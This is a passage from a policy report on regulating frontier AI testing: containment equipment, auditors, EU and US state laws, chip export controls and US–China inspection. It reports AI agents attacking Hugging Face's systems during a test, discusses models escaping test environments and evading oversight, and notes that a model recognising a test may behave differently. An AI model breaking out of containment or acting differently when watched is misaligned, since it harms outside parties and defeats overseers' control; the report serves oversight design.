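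OpenAI was also slow to notice, and logs are of limited use if nobody reads them in time. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

Nobody can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because developers have not published how many tests they ran without trouble. But even a low rate causes problems when tests are frequent. Suppose staff set up 1,000 environments a year, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of being open to the internet by mistake. The chance that at least one is open is

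1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent.

If an automatic check before each test caught 99 per cent of these mistakes, the chance would fall to about 1 per cent. Approving the environment's design once would not have the same effect, because the mistakes can happen each time someone sets up an environment.

### What is mandatory and what is voluntary

Developers of the most capable models now face the European Union's AI Act, an Illinois law (SB 315), two California laws (SB 813 and AB 1405), an accord signed at the White House, and their own pledges. None of these measures contains a fixed list of test equipment.

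| Rule or pledge | Whom it binds | Key date | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers | Enforced since 2 August 2026 | Commission can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers | 1 January 2028 | Annual independent audit |
| California SB 813 | State agency | 1 January 2028 | Criteria for officially designated auditors |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | 1 January 2029 | Compulsory registration |
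| White House accord | Nobody legally | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, outside assessment, board oversight |
| Anthropic and OpenAI pledges | Nobody legally | September 2026 | Outside evaluators working inside the company |

The European Union has the strongest powers. The Commission's AI Office can request technical documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) adds that the office can evaluate a model before release. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, which is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion.

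The office sent its first formal questions within a month of getting these powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, monitoring and independent evaluations. If the answers are inadequate, the office can then evaluate the model. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened and what the companies had changed since.

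Uuk also summarises an open letter from several civil society groups and researchers, who object that the most demanding European duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and test results.

**Illinois** will require audits of large AI developers, mainly to check whether they follow commitments they wrote themselves. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies this requirement to developers with revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. From 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance. The framework must cover subjects such as the security of unreleased models and the risk that a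 model evades oversight during internal use. The Act doesn't set a minimum standard for either, so a developer that commits to little can comply easily.

The fine for skipping the audit or breaking the framework is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A developer that expects to earn $10 billion a year from a new model would lose about $385 million by releasing it two weeks late. The fine alone would not persuade the company to wait while it repaired a test environment, because *L* in the compliance condition is too small even if *p* is 100 per cent.

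From January 2027 the Illinois Act will also require developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but it defines these incidents narrowly. If a model broke into another company's computers during a test without hurting anyone or causing a catastrophe, the developer might not have to report the break-in unless the model had deceived it in a way that materially raised the risk of a catastrophe.

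California regulates auditors without making developers hire them. SB 813 tells a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", but the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) states that developers don't have to hire one to operate in the state. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes the companion law, which from 2029 bars unregistered people from selling or conducting audits of compliance with state AI rules. These laws may raise the quality of audits, but they create little demand for them. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that campaigners had failed to get compulsory audits into the earlier California and New York laws on advanced models.

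The White House accord commits Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no common auditor or single testing method. The companies agreed to meet and develop standards, and according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that a new federal task force is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities by early February 2027, within 120 days of 4 October.

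Among the developers, Anthropic has gone furthest with its pledges. OpenAI said in October that it was still finalising contracts with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had just dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, staff who fear for their jobs will tell evaluators less, even if the evaluators have office passes.

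### When the equipment has to be ready

The simplest deadline is a calendar date, which Illinois has chosen. Skilled people are scarce, but workshop capacity, as with chips, is not an obstacle. If ten developers each needed a team the size of METR's six-person team at Anthropic, they would need 60 specialists in total, and most evaluators are small nonprofits. MultiState counts roughly a year and a half between the adoption of the Illinois law and the first audits, which gives auditors time to build expertise.

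A calendar deadline leaves unclear what must happen when a developer trains a new model. Governments could instead require the equipment before a large training run begins. The developer would then have a strong reason to finish installing it on time, because idle chips are expensive. It would also have a reason to describe the new model as an update of an old one, or to start the run early, as shipyards laid keels early to avoid stricter engine rules.

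The Illinois definition makes the second trick harder by adding later training to the original total. If a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and another 3 × 10²⁵ to improve it, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is over the threshold. A rule tied to training could count the same way and require the equipment before the developer starts the training that would take the total over the threshold.

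Release is easier for a regulator to observe, since customers can see it. From January 2027 Illinois will require a public report on each new model before or at release. But a requirement that applies only at release comes too late for containment, because internal models can also attack outside systems, as OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face during a test. By release, a developer may also have announced a date and have hundreds of millions of dollars at stake, so it will press evaluators to finish quickly.

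These triggers suit different equipment. Workspaces and reserved chips could have a calendar deadline, because a developer needs them whatever model it builds next. Isolation and logging should be working before anyone tests a new model with tools, which may happen during training. Release could then depend on whether evaluators got the access and time they were promised.

### Who could approve a test environment

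Type approval works when a manufacturer sells thousands of identical units. A test environment is mostly software that the developer's engineers change constantly, so approval of last year's version may reveal little about the current one. A regulator could approve a basic design and then require a test of each new environment, similar to a ship's commissioning test.

The tester could place a harmless server outside the environment and fail the environment if anything inside can reach the server. This would probably have caught an environment left connected to the internet by mistake. Passing the test would not prove that a more capable model couldn't find another way out, just as testing a ballast system in clean harbour water doesn't prove that it will work in a dirty port.

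The European AI Office is one candidate to approve environments, since it has appointed a scientific adviser on model testing and can demand corrections. According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission is also building its own secure test environments and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. A government environment would give the regulator control of the logs and the configuration. But if the developer had to send a copy of its model there, it could be stolen from a second place, and the government could misconfigure its environment too.

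Private firms could do the work under government supervision, as classification societies do for flag states. SB 813 requires California to consider, among other grounds for suspending a designated auditor, conflicts of interest, false statements and lapses in the auditor's own cybersecurity. In *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) asks who audits the AI auditors. Her company sells AI assessments, so she would gain from stricter accreditation, but the experience with ballast water approvals makes the question a fair one.

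The developer's own engineers know the system best and should test it every day, but they shouldn't be the only people who decide whether it passes.

### Choosing and paying the evaluators

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee must not depend on the audit's result. SB 813 has a similar rule on fees and allows payment at market rates.

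These rules still leave auditors with a reason to please clients who might hire them again. If an audit pays $1 million a year and a lenient auditor can expect to keep the work for ten years, an honest report that annoys the client could cost the auditor $9 million in later fees, even though the client must still pay for that report. In the Gujarat experiment, auditors became much more honest after researchers changed who chose, paid and checked them, which suggests that this incentive matters. An earlier version of AB 1405 would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client within 12 months of an audit, but the final law bars them only from seeking one during the audit.

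Anthropic's arrangements differ by evaluator. It pays Accenture directly and has run a joint business group with the firm since December 2025. In an open letter reported by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that evaluators working inside a developer shouldn't have other significant business with it. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that Anthropic's own criteria exclude evaluators that hold its shares or receive funding from it. The Accenture contract is hard to reconcile with these criteria unless evaluation fees don't count as funding.

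Anthropic has discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. The developer would then have no power over the nonprofits' income, but they would depend on donors, and there may be too few to pay for a yearly evaluation of every large developer.

A levy would avoid both difficulties. Illinois already plans to charge each large developer a share of the cost of running its law, and it could collect audit fees in the same way. A public body could then pay the evaluators and assign them to developers at random from a list of qualified firms. The assignment would not be very random at first, because there are only a handful of such firms and many have ties to particular developers.

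Control over publication matters as much as the fee. Anthropic requires evaluators with the most limited access to get approval before publishing. Those with more access, including METR, can publish without approval, but Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions. METR is allowed to object publicly to a redaction without revealing the redacted content, so readers can learn that something was removed.

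### What an inspector could check

An inspector on site could establish a good deal without understanding everything about the model:

- **Isolation.** The inspector can try to reach an outside server from every environment. A computer can do this quickly, so there is no need to pick a sample.
- **Completeness of the logs.** If the chips in the test area ran for 100,000 hours and the logs account for 90,000, the developer has to explain the rest.
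- **Alterations.** If an outside body holds the latest code from a tamper-evident log, the inspector can tell whether anyone has changed an earlier entry.
- **Identity of the model.** A similar code calculated from the model's files shows whether the version that evaluators tested is the version the developer releases.
- **Access.** Evaluators can report privately whether they got the interviews, records and computing time they were promised.

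None of these checks would find a second, undeclared test area. The inspector could compare electricity use or chip purchases with declared activity, but a large developer uses so many chips that a small secret test would be easy to hide. Employees are more likely to know about such a test, and the EU has opened an anonymous reporting channel for them.

Confidentiality also limits what inspectors can do. Illinois lets developers require auditors to work on the premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. A company has good reason to guard a model that could help criminals, but an auditor who can't take notes will struggle to repeat a calculation or answer a company that disputes the findings.

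The hardest thing to verify is whether the test results are informative. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test setting. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, adds that evaluations are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Perfect equipment would let evaluators run their tests properly, but the tests could still be uninformative or inaccurate.

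### A fixed list or a required result

An equipment standard would require developers to have the four items described above. It has most of the advantages that segregated tanks had over discharge limits. An inspector can see whether a log goes to an outside server, and a developer can't argue that the science is unsettled. The regulator can also check the equipment before a test, whereas a rule against harmful escapes applies only after an escape. A small agency could probably enforce the standard at the few companies that train the largest models.

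A detailed list of required equipment goes out of date. If a developer releases a major new model every six months, a list amended as slowly as IMO's technical rules would be three or four models behind. It might also force companies to keep a barrier that new models can defeat instead of replacing it with a better one. The incidents of 2026 show that a model can escape even when the company owns the right equipment.

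A performance standard would specify the required result, for example that no model under test may reach an outside system without permission. The developer could change its methods as often as it changed its models, but it would be in breach if a model escaped, however good its equipment looked. The developer knows its systems better than any regulator does, so it may also find a cheaper way to contain them.

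Serious escapes are rare, and rare failures are hard to measure. If a model does not escape in *n* independent test runs, a regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a model escapes less than once in 10,000 runs would therefore take about 30,000 runs without an escape. The result would apply only to that model in that environment, and a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere. If a model did escape, the developer might not notice or might have reasons not to report it. Limits on oil discharges had the same defect, because most violations took place where nobody was watching.

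Performance rules work better for containment than for model safety. Testers can define an unauthorised connection and look for one, but a requirement that a model be "safe" or "aligned" would depend on evaluations that evaluators themselves consider unreliable.

Combining the two rules looks better than using either alone. The law could require a short list of functions instead of particular products: isolation from outside networks, a log that leaves the developer's control within minutes, a workspace with defined access, and a minimum amount of computing time. Each environment would have to pass a connection test before use, and the developer would have to report every unauthorised connection, even if it did no harm. A technical body could update the tests several times a year without amending the law. SB 813 already directs California's agency to revise its criteria for auditors as technology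 changes.

The combination costs more to run, and it could give developers an excuse. If its approved environment failed, a company might say it had done everything the regulator asked, as shipowners could when approved ballast water systems failed tests. SB 813 takes a sensible approach to audits by letting a court consider, in a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, that the developer passed an audit, without letting the audit settle the case.

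## Enforcing AI equipment rules between states

A government can make developers on its own territory install test environments and logs, but it can't send inspectors to a developer in another country. Port states can inspect foreign ships because the ships have to come to their ports. An AI developer may never have to bring its equipment anywhere, but it needs chips, customers, and either a data centre to house the chips or a company that rents them out. Other states may control its access to some of these.

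### Four points of control

| Point of control | Who controls it | What a state can check | What refusal costs | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip exports | The United States and the few other countries that make advanced chips | Buyer, destination and perhaps later location | Future chips | Smuggling, renting, home-made chips |
| Data centres | Host state | Chips, electricity use, security | The site and the money invested in it | Building in another country |
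| Cloud services | The provider's country, or the country that controls its chips | Customer's identity and amount of computing | Rented computing power | Hidden owners, several small providers |
| Consumer markets | Importing state | Documents and the released model | Sales in that market | Staying out, or using the model only internally |

Control over chip exports is the closest AI equivalent to port control in shipping. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, suggest that hardware may be easier to control than algorithms or data, partly because two companies can't possess the same chip at once. But refusing to sell new chips doesn't affect the ones a buyer already has, and it puts less pressure on the buyer once there is another supplier.

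After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best NVIDIA chips it could buy with a licence. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying that China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably many years behind. If he is right, going without NVIDIA's chips still holds China back considerably, though an American official has an obvious reason to say that China is behind.

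A host state has the most direct power over a data centre because it can enter the building or cut off the electricity. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). But a host that wants investment has a reason to be lenient, as a flag state does. Hosts may also have fewer American facilities to inspect. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that Trump said he would not allow US companies to build data centres abroad.

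Cloud customers can use chips without owning or importing them. The US rule of November 2026, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China, or in certain other countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA cites an estimate that the limit equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 chips.

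If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, 750 chips would take about 39 days to train a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations, and more than ten years to train one at the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶. The limit is therefore low enough to catch any customer training one of the largest models at a single site.

The rule still applies after export. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that if a data centre later starts to supply such a customer, the change of use needs a licence. Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, or by 17 February 2027. The rule therefore covers many installed chips that the Chip Security Act would miss.

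Exporters must also make sure that data centres check who owns their customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that if a data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the government will presume that the exporter knows of a violation. This resembles a port's treatment of a ship without a certificate. The limit applies to the total across data centres that share work, even if a customer splits its work among several providers.

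The rule's legal basis is uncertain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously advised that its export rules did not cover renting out computing power, and had supported a bill to give it more authority. The House has passed a bill on remote access (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*), but it has not become law.

Enforcement may also suffer from a split within the government. BIS says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule. BIS has to enforce it, but is part of the Commerce Department, whose secretary has favoured selling American chips to China.

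An importing state can use access to its consumers as leverage. Trager and colleagues cite European privacy law, which large technology companies followed to keep their European customers and which influenced regulation in at least 120 countries. The developer in the earlier example expects to earn $10 billion a year from a new model and would lose about $385 million by releasing it two weeks late. It would accept that delay to keep any market that brings in more than 3.85 per cent of the model's annual revenue. A smaller market could not impose the delay alone, and market access gives a state little control over models that the developer uses only internally.

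### Certifying states

In **jurisdictional certification**, an international body certifies a state's regulatory system, not individual firms or products. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) for this purpose. The scheme would work as follows:

1. Participating states agree on minimum standards for civilian AI.
2. The IAIO checks whether each state has put them into law and can enforce them.
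3. Certified states bar imports of products whose supply chains include AI from uncertified states.
4. Certified states can also refuse to export AI inputs, such as specialised chips, to uncertified ones.

The standards could require a state to license large models, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than a set number of specialised chips, such as 1,000. Data centres would have to account for every such chip they bought, turn away unlicensed developers and report large training runs. The proposal's example threshold for models is 10²⁴ calculations. Illinois now uses a threshold 100 times higher, so the standards would need frequent revision.

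The proposal models its audits on those of ICAO and IMO, which assess governments but leave it to other states to refuse entry to an assessed country's airlines or ships. It also draws on the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering. FATF uses 11 outcomes to check whether a country's laws work in practice, and it publishes black and grey lists of countries with weak controls. An IAIO that also checked how laws work in practice could refuse to certify a state that had a strict AI law but didn't enforce it.

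States without enough technical staff could ask the IAIO to monitor their firms. The IAIO would then do much of what classification societies do for small flag states, except that firms would not choose their own inspector.

In the earlier example with 100 states, no state gained enough from punishing a defector to justify the effort. Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade restrictions a condition of certification, so that a state that failed to impose them could lose its own access to certified markets. Governments that wanted to avoid enforcement would then have to organise a change in the rules. They also cite a study which found that treaties linked to trade were more likely to achieve their aims, though governments may attach trade provisions mainly to treaties they already take seriously.

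The import ban would be hard to apply because a customs officer can't tell whether an engineer designed a car part with an AI model from an uncertified state. The parties to the Montreal Protocol gave up a similar ban on goods made with CFCs for this reason. A ban limited to AI services and models would be easier to enforce but would put less pressure on states outside the scheme.

Withholding chips from uncertified states is more practical, but Trager and colleagues expect certification to be a "necessary, but not a sufficient, condition" for chip exports, because governments also restrict them for other reasons. China could therefore meet every safety standard and still not get the best American chips, which would give it less reason to comply.

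The requirement to enforce also carries a risk, because if an important market left the scheme, other states might drop their restrictions and leave as well. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, think the scheme could start with just a few major states. It would then depend heavily on each of them.

Governments have not created an IAIO, but the United States has begun to judge other states' controls on its own. According to National Law Review, US officials reviewing licences for Malaysia and the four other countries singled out in the November rule will consider how effective each country's export controls are. Exports to American-owned companies there are generally exempt. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status under US export rules. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds that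 the United Arab Emirates faces a similar licence requirement, except for preapproved companies.

This is a form of jurisdictional assessment, but one government sets the standard, which concerns China's access to chips rather than the safety of AI models. The November rule also removed export controls on model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. The Biden administration had introduced those controls in January 2025, and nobody had enforced them.

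### Checking declared data centres

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 for verifying AI agreements rely on declared data centres, on-site inspection and monitoring devices. Each state would declare where its large data centres are and how many chips they hold. Inspectors would count chips, trace the cables between them and compare electricity use with the declaration. Between visits, monitoring devices would record the traffic among chips or what the chips were computing.

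Trager and colleagues cite a 2023 method by Yonadav Shavit for checking a training run. The chips would occasionally save a copy of the model during training. An inspector could then repeat short parts of the declared training and see whether they led from one saved copy to the next.

| Part of the system | What it would show | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chips | Who owns each chip and where it should be | An international register, and records for chips already sold |
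| Monitoring device | Whether chips are training a large model together | A device that both states trust and that doesn't expose the model |
| Repeated training | Whether the declared run really took place | Proof that it works on the largest runs against an operator trying to cheat |
| Location check | Whether a chip has left its declared site | Support on older chips and enough accuracy to identify a building |

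Inspectors could start counting chips and reading electricity meters with existing technology. These checks would show how much computing a site could do, but not what it was computing.

The register would also have to be very accurate. Under the same assumption about chip speed, training a model with 10²⁶ calculations in 90 days takes

10²⁶ / (4 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 32,000 chips.

If manufacturers have sold a country a million chips and inspectors find 970,000, the missing 30,000 may be broken, lost in old records or running in a secret data centre. A 3 per cent error would be enough to hide almost all the chips needed for the training run.

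### How far the comparison with shipping holds

Ports can enforce rules on a tanker by detaining it, but states can do little about an AI model once someone has copied it. A connection of ten gigabits a second can send one terabyte of model weights abroad in about 13 minutes. The original stays in place, and the recipient needs far less computing to run the model than training it took. Requirements for security, isolation and logging therefore have to apply while the developer still controls the only copy.

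A tanker owner usually can't earn much without entering foreign ports, but an American AI developer can train a model in the United States on chips bought there and sell it to American customers. Losing foreign markets would reduce the developer's income without forcing it to close. A developer in a smaller country is in a weaker position because it may depend on imported chips and foreign customers.

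Computing hardware is easier to control than software because few companies make the most advanced chips and large data centres are hard to hide. A training run on 32,000 chips, each needing 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, would use about 45 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Other governments could look for the power lines and cooling equipment in satellite pictures, though these would not show what the chips were doing.

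Trager and colleagues note that better algorithms can sharply reduce the computing needed for a given capability. If the requirement halved every year, a capability that takes 32,000 chips today would take 1,000 in five years. A site with 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts and could look like any small data centre. Inspecting large data centres can therefore delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, but it probably can't prevent it indefinitely.

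### When the enforcer needs inspecting

The United States could push for tanker rules partly because other countries' shipowners would bear much of the cost, whereas AI rules would apply to its own leading companies. In 2022, private investment in AI was about $47 billion in the United States, $13 billion in China and $4 billion in Britain, the next largest, according to figures that Trager and colleagues reproduce. The United States would be the country best able to punish violations of an international AI rule, so its own violations would be harder to punish.

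Other governments have some leverage over American AI companies. The European Union can fine American developers or restrict their sales, and American chip designers rely on factories in Taiwan. But the EU and Taiwan would risk retaliation if they used this leverage. In 2025 the United States threatened visa restrictions and port bans to stop a costly rule on ship fuel, and it could make similar threats over an AI rule. Several large markets acting together would be harder to punish, but they would first have to agree on what to demand.

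Trager and colleagues recognise that the major powers share an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from other countries but have diverging interests in AI. They suggest reserving seats on the IAIO's board for the states with the most advanced AI industries, as the IAEA does for states advanced in nuclear technology. Those states would also remain responsible for inspecting their own firms. These terms would make joining easier for them but would also give them a large say over whether their own supervision was good enough.

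The same proposal quotes Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, who compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company. He suspected that people would trust an inspection less if the owner of the house carried it out.

### The US–China talks

Trump and Xi agreed to start a dialogue on AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. In September the White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China's account also describes a channel for reporting AI incidents (Mint, *US-China AI hotline?*).

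Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Afterwards he said Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported more generally that Xi said AI should remain under human control, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

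Trump also announced "joint guardrails" on 20 November, but gave no details. Neither government has announced inspections or equipment requirements as part of the talks. The two presidents were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

Even the incident channel needs some domestic regulation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each country would first have to make its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the reports. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most that US-China relations allow.

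### Arguments over reciprocal inspection

Under reciprocal inspection, the United States and China would send inspectors to each other's AI facilities. Each government could tell critics at home that it was getting the same access it gave. The inspectors would also have little reason to be lenient, unlike an auditor whom the developer chooses and pays.

There is a precedent from the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty that banned certain missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union each stationed inspectors outside one of the other's missile plants, and the arrangement lasted 13 years. Those inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would, because they could measure whatever left the factory, whereas AI models can be sent out over a network.

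The main objection is that inspectors could steal secrets. Trager and colleagues write that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn about nuclear technology, which is one reason the proposal leaves advanced firms to their own governments. Because the United States has the lead, it would probably lose more than China if each side's inspectors learned how the other trained its models. Inspectors would also learn where the most valuable data centres were and how they were protected, which could help an attacker.

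Inspection of declared sites would not rule out undeclared ones, and a rival's inspectors might exaggerate small faults for political reasons. A monitoring device that reported only whether a site had kept to the rules would reduce the risk of exposing secrets, but both sides would have to trust the device itself. If one country built it, the other would suspect that it had a hidden function.

Neither country has an obvious penalty to impose if the other refuses inspection. The United States already denies China its best chips for reasons unrelated to safety, and threatening to withhold them can't make China comply if it won't get them anyway. The US rule on rented computing took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

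The United States could instead offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but it would give up part of the advantage the controls are meant to protect. Keeping chip exports out of the AI talks would remove the most obvious thing to bargain with, although Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told AFP, in the report carried by TAG24, that it might improve the atmosphere.

The two countries could start with equipment that can be inspected without revealing much about the models. Inspectors from one country could watch the other's regulator check whether a test environment can reach an outside server. They would need to see whether the connection was blocked, but not the model's weights or training methods.
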